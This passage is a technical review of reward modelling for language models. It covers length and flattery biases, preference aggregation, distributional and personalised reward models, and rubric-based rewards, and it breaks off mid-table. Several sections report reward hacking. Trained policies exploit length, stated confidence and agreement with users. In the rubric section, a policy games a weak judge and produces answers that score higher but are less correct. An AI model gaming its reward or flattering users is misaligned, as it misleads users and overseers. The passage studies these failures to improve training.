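$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

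Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models chose among 64 responses, the average absolute correlation between reward and length for the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. With four of the five reward models, the chosen responses also did better against a reference model after adjusting for length. This is the best recent evidence that such a correction helps with selection, but Fein and Lamparth led both the new method's evaluation and the retest of its rival, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

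Their tests also show that a developer can overcorrect for length bias. They paired wrong answers to maths problems with correct answers of about the same length, and then with correct answers almost three times as long. An older reward model did much better when the correct answer was long. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove length bias, did worse, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

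### Removing features without a list

Correcting features one at a time requires a list of them, and no such list is complete. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts characters, line breaks, bold markers and exclamation marks. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) need no list because they swap responses between prompts.

Suppose bold text is more common in the preferred responses. RRM pairs a plain response that lost its comparison with a bold response that won on a different prompt. The plain response now wins on its own prompt because the bold response is off topic. When both responses come from other prompts, RRM labels the pair a tie, whatever their format. Formatting and length alone then no longer predict the winner. The longer response was preferred in about 60% of the original pairs, while the augmented data was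 much more balanced.

This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose by 14 points on difficult chat comparisons but fell by 4 on reasoning, perhaps because style matters less in maths and code. The team also used DPO to train policies on pairs labelled by different reward models. The length-adjusted win rate estimates how often a policy's answers would win if they were as long as the answers they are compared with.

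| Reward model | Length-adjusted win rate | Plain win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

RRM did best on both measures, but it was trained on more than three times as many examples as the ordinary reward model, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that this kind of augmentation is effective.

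Swapping prompts can remove only features unrelated to the prompt. A response that agrees with a user's mistaken claim is on topic, so RRM would label it better than any response from another prompt, and removing this kind of flattery requires a different method.

Causal reward models are meant to give the same score when only an irrelevant feature of a response changes. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to training data so that it correlated with correct answers. Policies trained with its causal reward model used the phrase less often than those trained with an ordinary one. But a fixed phrase is much easier to isolate than real flattery. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the model's internal representation into a part that should affect the reward and a part that shouldn't. On maths answers, the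 average reward barely varied with length (standard deviation 0.03).

Other methods limit how much information about the response can reach the score, so that the model keeps only what is most useful for predicting preferences. This should discard rare quirks, but length predicts ratings well and takes little information to represent. The model could therefore keep length and drop subtler features.

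### When one bias replaces another

Removing a feature from the reward doesn't stop the policy from exploiting others. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with a penalty for each token. The strongest penalty shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy on these questions. Multiple-choice accuracy held steady, so a developer who checked only that and length would have missed both problems.

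A likely reason is that hedging takes words, so penalising length also penalises admitting doubt. Shorter responses can also be more flattering. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no clear effect on how often the policy gave in to users. The experiment used only one policy and one reward model, and Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model already penalised long correct answers. The added penalty may therefore have been far larger than any remaining bias towards length.

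Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't rule out this kind of failure. They construct four cases with different starting policies but the same reward model, correction and test results. After training, one policy improves, one improves but picks up a new bias, one swaps the old bias for another without improving, and one gets worse because the correction removed too much. A developer couldn't tell these cases apart even if they knew the true reward of every test response. They have to train or select with the corrected reward model, measure the quality of the results, and track other features such as confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published works Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported doing all of this.

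### Confidence and flattery

Confidence is hard to remove because it can be informative. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, and five reward models' accuracy at ranking those answers above wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models favoured the one without the hedge.

In another test, the researchers tried each answer with a label of low, medium or high confidence and recorded which label scored highest. In one Skywork model, removing the directions associated with confidence raised the correlation between that label and whether the model had ranked the answers correctly from 0.18 to 0.39. Doing the same to another Skywork model lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, which suggests that its scores for confidence had reflected real knowledge.

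Agreement with the user is even harder to correct. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a single direction from the activations couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. This makes sense because agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, and identifying those cases requires information about the correct answer.

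### Who decides which features don't count?

Each of these corrections depends on a designer's judgment that some predictor of people's choices shouldn't affect the reward. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier corrections for length lowered accuracy because they ignored its legitimate influence on preferences. For example, someone who asks for a detailed explanation may want a long one. The paper's method treats length differently depending on the prompt.

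Zhao and colleagues' method makes a reward model less accurate on pairs where people preferred the longer response and more accurate on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. They defend the loss by arguing that the model has stopped using length as a shortcut, since counting words would be enough to get every pair with a longer preferred response right. But removing a real preference for thoroughness could change accuracy in the same way, so these results can't be used to tell which explanation is correct.

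More comparisons of the same kind may not settle the question either. Suppose a rater's choice depends on a weighted sum of quality and length, and the two rise together perfectly in the data. Liu, Xiong and colleagues point out that a model with all its weight on quality and a model with some on length then make identical predictions. Evaluation also requires a decision about length. In their table of DPO policies, ODIN beats the ordinary reward model by 15 points if the win rate adjusts for length and loses by 4 if it doesn't.

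New comparisons could help settle whether the model should ignore a particular feature, such as length. Raters could compare an answer with a padded version that contains the same information. If they split evenly, length was only correlated with what they wanted in the original comparisons. Raters could also compare the answer with a longer version that adds useful explanation. If they prefer the longer version, a correction that removes all effect of length would go too far.

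To test whether a reward model should ignore flattery or a confident tone, a developer could ask the same raters to choose between answers twice, first quickly and then after checking the facts. Suppose 65% first choose a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one, but only 20% do so after checking. The developer would then have good reason to train on the second set of choices. If most raters still preferred a warm tone after reflection, removing it would impose the developer's taste on them.

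Experts with more time could better judge whether a proof or a medical explanation is correct. They are less reliable judges of length, because an explanation that seems padded to an expert may be what a beginner needs. Designers would still have to decide whose judgment counts and what raters should know before they reconsider their ratings, but they wouldn't have to guess whether those raters value length.

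## What does a comparison reveal about the people who made it?

The Bradley-Terry model treats each choice between two responses as noisy evidence of which has the higher reward. This assumption can be wrong even when raters are careful and have checked the facts. They may be judging something other than reward, or they may disagree for reasons that aren't in the reward model's input. In both cases, a reward model can predict the choices accurately and still give scores that are wrong for training a policy.

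### Reward or regret

In much of reinforcement learning, people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, called segments, rather than written responses. Developers usually assume that people prefer the segment with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards the agent collects during it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people instead compare how good the agent's decisions were.

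Suppose an agent has to reach a goal and gets a reward of −1 for every step. One segment shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual assumption implies that people will split evenly between them. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the first.

Their alternative uses regret. So far, regret has meant the true reward lost by acting on a learned reward model. Here it means the true reward lost during a segment compared with the best possible decisions. If V*(s) is the most reward the agent can still collect from state s, and chance plays no part, the regret of a segment is

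$$V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\text{partial return} + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

Two steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. Two steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent has used up two steps and needs two more to get back. With this difference, the same logistic function gives a 98% chance that a person prefers the first segment. Knox and colleagues remove the effect of luck on outcomes, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

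To test this, they asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare segments from a delivery game played on a grid. The agent gained 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for running into a sheep, and lost a small amount for most moves. The regret model predicted people's choices better than partial return did, and the reward functions learned with it led to better policies. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that a third assumption, change in expected return, also fits human preferences better than partial return.

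These results come from a simple game in which people can probably see the best route. The regret model assumes that people recognise good decisions, and Knox and colleagues expect this to be true less often when raters lack expertise. They also suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the researchers ask.

### When an advantage passes for a reward

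*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the developer wrongly assumes they judge by partial return. The reward model then learns the optimal advantage of each action, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any other, with a size equal to the reward lost by choosing it.

With a perfectly learned advantage, the mistake wouldn't change which policy is best. When chance plays no part and later rewards count in full, the advantage of moving from state s to s′ is

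$$r + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

This is the true reward plus one of Ng and colleagues' harmless shaping bonuses, with V* as the potential. The best policy scores 0 at every step, and any policy that makes a worse decision scores less in total.

But a developer who assumes partial return can't detect a constant added to every step by comparing segments of equal length. Suppose the learned advantages are all 1.5 too high. In the task with the goal, a step away has a true advantage of −2 and a step back has 0, so a round trip scores −2 + 2(1.5) = 1. The agent can keep raising its total by walking back and forth without ever reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues describe the same danger for learned rewards, since changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 leaves every comparison the same but makes the agent avoid the goal.

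Learned advantages can also go out of date. If a road on the best route closes, a reward of −1 per step still gives the agent a reason to find a detour. But the learned advantage of driving down that road stays 0, so an agent that keeps driving at the barrier scores as well as any other agent.

### Whole responses from language models

Most of these problems disappear when people compare complete responses to a single prompt. Knox and colleagues show that regret and partial return make the same predictions if both segments start in the same state, end the task and involve no randomness. Two complete responses meet these conditions. The best achievable reward is the same for both, so it cancels out, and no reward can follow either response, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites a 2024 result that the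 standard method for fine-tuning language models can be derived by assuming that preferences reflect either regret or partial return.

The two assumptions differ again when people judge one part of a longer interaction. Suppose a user makes a vague request, and a rater prefers a clarifying question to a guess. The question is a good decision because it makes a better answer possible later. If the developer adds up the scores for every turn and good decisions happen to have positive scores, a policy can get a higher total by continuing to ask questions than by answering. The same could happen with a coding agent if people rate its individual steps. Knox and colleagues' human evidence comes from a grid game, so it doesn't show how often raters of conversations judge this way.

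### A majority with little at stake

Disagreement between raters is a problem even for single responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns from their feedback to mention it less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need the money.

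The table adds some invented numbers for how much each group benefits from two answers.

| Group | Share of users | Answer without the grant | Answer with the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Lower income | 40% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average benefit | | 0.40 | 0.66 |

If everyone chooses the answer that is better for them, the answer that leaves out the grant wins 60% of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model then scores that answer log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher and predicts the choice probabilities exactly. If a policy initially gives each answer half the time, training it on these scores with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of leaving out the grant by about 58, so the policy leaves it out 98% of the time. The average benefit falls from 0.53 to 0.40.

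More comparisons or a different loss function wouldn't fix this. If the answer with the grant were worth only 0.15 to lower-income students, its average benefit would be 0.36, and leaving out the grant would be better on average. Yet people would make the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from such data, even with unlimited comparisons. They call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. It can be the rater's identity, the criterion the rater was using, or a lapse of attention.

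Raters would reveal more if they were less consistent, as Skalse and colleagues found for noisy comparisons. Suppose each person's choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, with that person's own benefits as the rewards. Higher-income users would then choose the answer without the grant only 52% of the time, lower-income users would choose the answer with the grant 69% of the time, and the answer with the grant would win 56% of all comparisons. But a developer has no guarantee that real people's choices vary by the amount Bradley-Terry predicts.

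### The voting rule inside the loss function

When there are more than two responses, standard training combines people's preferences by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each response by its average chance of winning against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by Borda count when raters disagree because of hidden context. They assume unlimited data, in which every pair is equally common, and a model that can fit any set of scores.

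When the loss is at its minimum, the number of wins the model predicts for each response equals the number that response actually has. Raising a response's score raises its predicted wins, so the response with more actual wins must have the higher score.

Suppose the developer adds a third answer to the comparisons, a muddled explanation of the grant. Everyone prefers the clear explanation to the muddled one. Higher-income users rank the answer without the grant above both explanations, while lower-income users rank it below both.

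| Answer | Share of wins against each of the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Without the grant | 60% against clear, 60% against muddled | 60% |
| Clear explanation | 40% against none, 100% against muddled | 70% |
| Muddled explanation | 40% against none, 0% against clear | 20% |

The reward model now gives the clear explanation the highest score, although 60% of people still prefer the answer without the grant to either alternative. Nobody's preferences have changed, and the policy should never give the new answer. With the benefits in the first table, the change helps people on average, but it would hurt them if the grant answer were worth only 0.15 to lower-income students. In both cases, the outcome depends on which responses the developer happened to include.

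People can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the higher-income users claimed to prefer the muddled explanation to the clear one, the clear one's average would fall to 40%, and the answer without the grant would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this incentive to misreport is well known in voting theory, and that raters who want to influence a reward model have it too.

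They also show that the Borda count replaces each person's benefit from a response with its percentile among all the responses, then averages the percentiles. When most responses are about equally good for someone and a few are much better or worse, this gives too little weight to the extremes. That is unfair to students who depend on the grant. But Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to a small group with extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

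Hidden context does not always distort the learned ranking. If it adds the same kind of independent noise to every response, the ranking matches the order of average benefits. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting this condition, but disagreement about the grant does not, because that disagreement depends on what an answer says.

### Luck in place of people

Luck can produce the same error without any disagreement between people. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for ranking robot policies from repeated trials, gives a hypothetical example. A steady policy completes most of its task every time, scoring 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability, for an average of 0.85. An erratic policy scores 1 in 70% of trials and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.7. If the higher score wins each comparison, the erratic policy wins 70% of the time despite its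 lower average.

Their example also has a third policy, which scores 1 in 30% of trials and 0 otherwise. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all three ranks the erratic policy first, and more data only makes that ranking more certain. The trials correspond to the voters. The erratic policy is slightly better in 70% of trials and much worse in the other 30%.

Badithela and colleagues recommend ranking robots by measured progress, since anyone can observe how much of a task a robot has completed. They accept that comparisons are useful for chatbots, which have no precise measure of quality. Their example is artificial, and the faults they report in Bradley-Terry rankings of real robots are mostly overconfidence when there are few trials. Still, a similar error could affect people's votes on language models if one model is usually slightly better but occasionally disastrous.

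### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of possible scores. In one version, the distribution for each response is normal, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The predicted chance that people prefer response a to response b is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

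where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels. The disagreement within an ensemble of reward models comes partly from limited data, but this spread is meant to represent disagreement that would remain with unlimited data.

The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which half the raters chose the more helpful response and the other half chose the less harmful one. The reward models had no information about which criterion each rater had used. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving harmful help, the researchers measured how often each reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one. For ordinary prompts, they measured how accurately each reward model predicted which response raters found more helpful.

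| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, all data | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious rule | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels, all data | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed levels, cautious rule | 13.4% | 66.2% |

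The cautious rule scores a response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, so a response scores poorly if some raters would strongly object to it. Without this rule, both distributional models preferred the harmful response more often than the ordinary model did. So learning the distribution helped only with a rule for using it. The test only compared pairs of responses, so it doesn't show how a policy trained with the cautious rule would behave.

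The distributions did show that the data mixed two questions. In the version that used normal distributions, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer could treat a low figure like this as a warning and find out what the raters disagree about.

The learned distributions don't necessarily match people's real benefits. The method treats the scores of two responses as separate random draws, although the same person judges both. In the two-answer grant example, if the scores were drawn separately from the true benefits, the answer without the grant would win only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of comparisons, but it actually wins 60%. The model must learn different distributions to fit the data.

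Even with correct distributions, the developer would still have to choose a rule. The average and the cautious rule both favour mentioning the grant, while majority vote favours leaving it out. But the cautious rule would also choose a joke that everybody finds dull over one that 98% of people love and 2% hate.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a newer version of the idea, in which a language model assigns a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. The distribution can have two peaks, for example when half the raters would give a response 9 and half would give it 1. Its average is 5, the same as for a response that everyone rates 5, so a policy trained on the average gets the same reward for both.

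The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks, compared with 68.6 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model, but the Bradley-Terry model scored higher on the benchmark of human preferences, 68.3 to 63.9. The models differ in more than their method, and the benchmarks test accuracy, not whether a distribution matches the real disagreement between raters. Labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" supply some of the information about absolute quality that comparisons lack. Adding them raised the average by 0.3 to 1 point on the three benchmarks without known contamination.

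### Scoring several attributes

A reward model can also score qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity separately. Separate scores distinguish a correct but confusing response from a clear but mistaken one. A developer still needs to decide how much each quality counts in order to choose between them.

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train one model to produce both kinds of score. One output learns a Bradley-Terry score from comparisons, and the others learn to predict ratings of individual attributes. All the outputs share one internal representation of the response. A developer can then use the Bradley-Terry score, the average of the attribute scores, or the average of both.

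They tested the model with PPO and with best-of-N sampling (up to 405 samples), using prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward. The combined model beat an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and ODIN, whose quality score excludes length. ODIN improved the true reward slightly under best-of-N but lowered it during PPO. Combining the scores of two separately trained reward models, one for comparisons and one for attributes, worked well with PPO but did worse than the ordinary model with best-of-N.

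The Bradley-Terry score alone did about as well as an average of that score and the attribute scores. The attribute ratings therefore seem to have helped mainly by improving the shared representation, and a developer could ignore the attribute scores when choosing a response. Zhang, Liu and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this. Under certain assumptions, including a positive correlation between the two kinds of score, a high Bradley-Terry score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. That guarantee may be weak, and one attribute can still be very poor if the others make up for it.

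Weighting attributes equally is also a choice about what matters. If raters give higher verbosity ratings to longer answers, a plain average that includes verbosity rewards length. And since the stand-in for the true reward was a single learned score, the experiment can't show whether the policies balanced the attributes well.

### Preferences that go in circles

Sometimes no set of scores can reproduce the majority's choices. Suppose a third of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each response wins half its comparisons, so the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score. It predicts 50% for every pair, with a log loss of 0.69, whereas predicting the true frequencies would give 0.64.

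A pairwise model takes both responses as input and predicts which one people prefer. Its predictions don't have to follow a single order, so it can represent the cycle exactly. But a policy still needs a rule for choosing, because every response loses to another. Choosing by average win rate, which is the Borda count again, gives a three-way tie. Another rule is to choose a policy that no alternative beats more than half the time. In this example, that policy gives each response a third of the time.

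*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* tests a pairwise model and a Bradley-Terry model, both built by DeepSeek with 27 billion parameters. The pairwise model averaged 69.0 on the four benchmarks, against 68.6 for the Bradley-Terry model. Without RewardBench, which has known problems with contaminated data, the Bradley-Terry model leads by 64.3 to 62.9. These results are no evidence that pairwise models are more accurate in general, and they don't measure how common cycles are. Pairwise models are also slower for best-of-N, since comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 comparisons instead of 16 scores.

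### A reward model for each user

A reward model whose input includes who is asking could reward recommending the grant to the students who need it and leaving it out for everyone else. No voting rule is then needed, as long as the policy also receives this information and the response affects nobody else.

If one policy must serve everyone without that knowledge, the developer has to combine the users' scores. Averaging them is risky because a score gap reflects how consistently a person chooses, which may differ from how much they care. With separate Bradley-Terry models, a user who chooses short answers over long ones 95% of the time gets a gap of 2.9, while a user who chooses long answers 60% of the time gets a gap of 0.41. The first user would count about seven times as much in the average, even if the second cared more.

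*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether reward models can predict individual preferences, using questions from 2,830 users. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that met the user's personal criteria and one that avoided them. Human raters scored the first kind between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 on those criteria and the second kind below 1.5. The first kind also scored somewhat higher on general helpfulness, averaging about 4.9 compared with 4.4, so a reward model could choose correctly in some pairs without knowing anything about the user.

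The weak correlations between accuracy on this benchmark and policy results are based on only six reward models. The next table averages their results over the three subject areas. Higher policy scores mean the answers met more of the users' criteria. The starting policy scored 0.136.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
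| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate reward model produced the best policy in both tests, but the least accurate one produced the second best. Leaving out the least accurate model raises the rank correlation from 0.26 to 0.70 for best-of-N and from 0.37 to 0.90 for PPO. The paper calls accuracy on its benchmark a faithful predictor of policy quality, but that claim is far too strong when the results depend so heavily on one model. The two benchmarks it was compared with did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

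These six models were general reward models, and they received no information about the user in the benchmark's standard test. Adding the user's past questions and comments to the input lowered accuracy, probably because their training had not included such information. Reward models designed for personalisation had mixed results. Some of those based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama were clearly more accurate than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, but with a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the ordinary model without user information was more accurate than all of them. The benchmark has only one question per user, so the researchers had to adapt methods that normally learn from several.

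A more successful approach was to train a separate language model to turn a user's history into a short list of criteria for the current question. Giving the reward models this list recovered the lost accuracy and often improved on the original result. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly at least 97.8% of the time with the user's true criteria and at most 75.9% without them. But the model had also written the answers from those criteria, which probably made them easier for it to recognise.

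## Do written criteria represent preferences better than a learned score?

Reward models predicted individual users' choices better when given a written list of what each user wanted. Rubrics replace the learned score with written criteria for each prompt, so in principle a policy can't raise its reward with features that nobody listed. First-draft rubrics have produced worse policies than a learned score did, but refined rubrics have produced better ones. Even good rubrics have led to answers that score higher but serve the reader worse.

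### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each criterion in a rubric has a weight. A judge, usually a language model, reads the prompt and the response and answers yes or no to each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the response meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, v_i(x,y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here w_i is the weight of criterion i, and v_i is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Some rubrics also list faults with negative weights. In a common version, these weights lower the numerator but don't count in the denominator.

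*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) gives a short rubric for the question of what to do when someone has chest pain. A response could tell the reader to call an ambulance and get to a hospital, then recommend a dangerous dose of a heart drug.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Advises immediate emergency evaluation | 2 | Yes |
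| Mentions calling emergency services | 2 | Yes |
| Mentions symptoms that make the case more urgent | 1 | No |
| Gives unsafe medication instructions | −2 | Yes |

The response earns (2 + 2 − 2)/5 = 0.4, but would earn 0.8 without the drug advice. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of the safe response against the unsafe one by e⁴, or about 55. The score also depends heavily on exact wording. The published example words the last criterion as "avoids" unsafe instructions but keeps the weight of −2, so a judge that followed it literally would take two points from every safe response.

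Unlike a gap between Bradley-Terry scores, a gap between rubric scores comes from weights that the author picked, and no human comparison is needed.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls the weighted average explicit aggregation. In the alternative, implicit aggregation, the judge sees all the criteria at once and gives one overall score. Ahmadi and colleagues build their reward from separate verdicts because these preserve partial credit.

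### The case for criteria

A learned reward model can use anything that predicts people's choices, including length. The chest pain rubric has no criterion for length, so padding doesn't raise the score unless it meets one of the existing criteria. A developer can also see why a response scored 0.4 and change the rubric if the reason is bad.

Rubrics may also make better use of responses from stronger models. Errors in scoring the best responses do the most damage under strong optimisation, but the starting policy rarely produces such responses. Stronger language models produce them easily, but a reward model trained on them may learn to reward those models' style.

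Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on GPT-4.1's choices between medical answers. They used each reward model to train Qwen3-8B-Base, then had GPT-4.1 compare the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The trained model won 26.8% of the comparisons when the reward model had learned from Qwen3-8B-Base's own answers, and 22.4% when it had learned from Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Using both raised the win rate to 30.7%, but the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, stayed at about 0.30. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra answers taught the reward model to favor superficial features that impress a judge.

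A rubric's author can study the same strong answers and write down what they contain, leaving out their style. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares checklists that a language model wrote from the instruction alone with checklists it wrote after seeing candidate responses. In a blind comparison, GPT-4o rated the checklists based on responses as more objective and more likely to test one thing at a time.

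### Refining a rubric with better examples

In the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt and gave every criterion a weight from 1 to 3. It then compared two responses and added or rewrote criteria to capture their differences. In the longer version, the researchers scored a pool of responses with the current rubric, gave the top two to GPT-4.1, and repeated the process with the new rubric.

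One prompt describes a girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye, chills and double vision. Two responses identified an infected blood clot behind the eyes, called it an emergency and recommended antibiotics. Each scored 18 out of 20, so training would not favor either. The refined rubric included criteria for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and for noting that other nerves might be affected. Only one response met these criteria, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. At β = 0.1, that gap would multiply the odds of the better response by about 3.

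The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse great ones from 16 leading models. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked the criteria during training. The table shows results in the health domain and how often the rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preferences on pairs of stronger and weaker responses to 1,000 training prompts.

| Rubric | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench | Agreement, stronger responses | Agreement, weaker responses |
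|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with one great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined with four diverse great pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Better examples improved the rubrics mostly by helping them distinguish between strong responses. The last step, using diverse examples, doesn't fit this explanation because it improved the policy even though agreement on stronger responses fell slightly. Ties count as errors, so agreement below 50% doesn't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. In longer training runs, policies trained with the initial rubrics or with a single refinement peaked early and then declined, while those trained with rubrics from the diverse examples kept their gains for much longer.

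GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the winners. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup to isolate the effect of refinement, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold reward model. The win rates therefore measure how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences, which may differ from people's. Scores also rose on HealthBench, which is a more independent test. But HealthBench also scores answers by checking criteria, so it may miss the same things as the training rubrics.

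The initial rubrics did worse than the Bradley-Terry model trained on the policy's own answers, by 21.7% to 26.8%. Writing the preferences down was therefore not enough, and the advantage came from refining the rubrics. The comparison may be unfair to learned scores. The Bradley-Terry model started from Llama 3.1 8B while the policy was a Qwen model, and Malik and colleagues found that such mismatches hurt training. It also learned from only a few thousand comparisons, while Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others have trained successful reward models on up to 20 million.

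### When the judge gives credit by mistake

A rubric reward can fail because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these failures in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy to answer medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the same responses against the same criteria.

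Before training, the weak judge looked usable because it agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and wrongly gave credit on only 10%. During training, all three panel members rejected 39% by weight of the criteria for which the weak judge had just begun to give the policy credit, and this share rose to 65% by the end. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The rubric reward from the weak judge kept rising while the reward based on the panel's verdicts levelled off. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way.

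The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The judge gave full credit when a response met only part of a compound criterion, when it only implied the required claim, or when it mentioned a related idea instead of the exact one. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria should reduce the first group, but the other two depend on how strictly a judge reads.

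Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without the panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. Within each training run, this measure correlated at 0.91 or higher with the panel's reward. In training with the weak judge, it peaked midway, near the peak in the panel's reward, while the weak judge's own scores did not indicate that training should stop.

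### When the rubric leaves something out

A better judge did not solve the second problem. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the policy trained with the strong judge on medical questions to the original policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness.

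Mahmoud and colleagues classified nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature. Only 8.6% of the weight concerned errors or things to avoid.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
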